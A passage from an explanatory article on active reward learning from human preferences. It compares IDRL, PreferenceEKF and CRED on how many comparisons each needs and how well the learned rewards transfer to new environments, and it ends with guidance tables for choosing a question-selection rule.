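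The figure of 40 also leaves out some feedback. After each new answer, the learner trained two controllers and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time in test runs. With a real person, each of these choices would require another comparison, up to 20 in total. The study covers one simulated system and doesn't vary how accurately the controller plans.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) avoid planning during questioning. Their method, PreferenceEKF, represents uncertainty about a neural reward model in a small subspace of its parameters, usually with 200 dimensions. After each answer, it updates this uncertainty with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements. The learner can then sample many reward models with little computation and choose, from a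 fixed pool, the question that would reveal the most about the parameters.

Tests of the method used 60 comparisons on each of 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for robot control and maze navigation. Over 12 seeds, the method predicted new preferences at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty, and it trained about five times faster than an ensemble of separate networks. Of the three rules tested for choosing questions, information gain was the only one that never did worse than random selection with any of the five methods. The other two rules were based on disagreement between models and on uncertainty about the answer.

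The final policies differed much less than the reward models did. Zhou and Biyik trained every policy from the recorded behaviour with the same algorithm, and all the active methods led to similar performance, about as good as training on the true reward or slightly worse. Better reward predictions therefore didn't produce clearly better decisions. Every reward model may have been good enough for these tasks, or the recorded behaviour may have limited how much the policies could differ. The study doesn't include a planner-based rule or vary the quality of the final planner, so it supports information gain as a strong option that takes little compute, but doesn't show that it beats IDRL.

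### Using the reward in another environment

IDRL is designed to learn enough to act well in one environment, which can be a disadvantage if the learned reward will later guide decisions elsewhere. In the opening example with four foods, IDRL queries only the apple and the corn. Suppose the robot then moves to a house where it must choose between routes to the cherry and the pear. If the two rewards are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, guessing loses 0.56 on average, while a learner that had queried all four foods would lose nothing.

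But if the person is still available, the robot can ask about the cherry and the pear when it needs to. It will then have asked four questions, as many as if it had asked about everything at the start. If it never moves, it saves two questions. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the person can answer more questions later. A robot that stays with its user can learn what it needs as it goes, but a company can't do this if it collects answers once and then deploys a reward model in many places.

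A learner that asks about everything can't learn every reward accurately from a limited number of answers, and it may use them on states that won't matter in any future environment. Lindner and colleagues accept that IDRL may not be the best method for learning rewards that transfer, and suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments instead.

An earlier version of CRED provides some evidence for that approach. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) learned rewards from questions about one set of environments and tested them in others. One test used 15 × 15 grids with different terrain, and the other used delivery routes on a real street map. The table shows the average percentage of the optimal reward that the resulting policies lost in the new environments.

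| How the learner produced its questions | Grids | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories, ranked by information gain | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Planning for the mean reward, with some random actions | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Planning for the mean reward in designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Planning for sampled rewards | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Planning for sampled rewards in designed environments | 0.70% | 0.01% |

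Planning for sampled rewards in a single environment transferred no better than random trajectories, and did worse on the street map. Designing environments for the mean reward didn't help consistently either. Only the combination of the two had a much lower average loss in both tests, but Tung and colleagues found that its advantage was statistically significant only on the grids.

One explanation is that different rewards can lead to the same choices in a single environment. If the grassy route is always the shortest, a person's choice of that route doesn't show whether they like grass or short trips. Adding a long grassy route can distinguish the two, but planning more carefully in the same environment can't.

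IDRL could use the same idea by keeping a candidate list for each of several representative environments, with one reward posterior shared by all of them. The learner could then choose the question that removes the most variance from the leading differences in return across those environments. With three environments and five candidates in each, a refresh would take 15 planner runs instead of five, so the questions would have to save more answers to justify the extra planning.

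### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on the price of an answer, how reliable the planner is, and whether the reward has to work elsewhere.

| Situation | Rule to try first |
|---|---|
| Answers are cheap, or the learner doesn't trust its posterior | Random questions |
| The reward has few parameters, or has to work in many unknown environments | Information gain about the reward |
| Answers are expensive, many rewards don't affect the decision, and the planner passes the earlier checks | Planner-based questions |
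| Answers are expensive, but the planner is unreliable or later environments are uncertain | A mixture |

Under a mixed rule, the learner can first choose questions by information gain about the reward, while the posterior is too broad for a few candidate policies to represent it. Once new samples keep giving the same best policies, the learner can switch to planner-based questions and ask one random question in ten in case the candidate set is missing a policy. If the reward may be useful elsewhere, the learner can consider every question that removes at least, say, 90% as much variance from the leading difference in return as the best question does, and ask the one that reveals most about the reward overall. This gives up little in the current environment and may help in the next.

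The learner can also test whether planning saves enough answers to justify its use. After each refresh, it can find the question that maximizes information gain about the reward and compute how much that question reduces the variance of the leading difference in return. If information-gain questions regularly remove more than about 83% as much variance as planner-based ones, planning is unlikely to save the 17% of answers needed to break even at the first set of prices. The learner can then stop refreshing its candidates and keep the remaining planner runs for the final policy.
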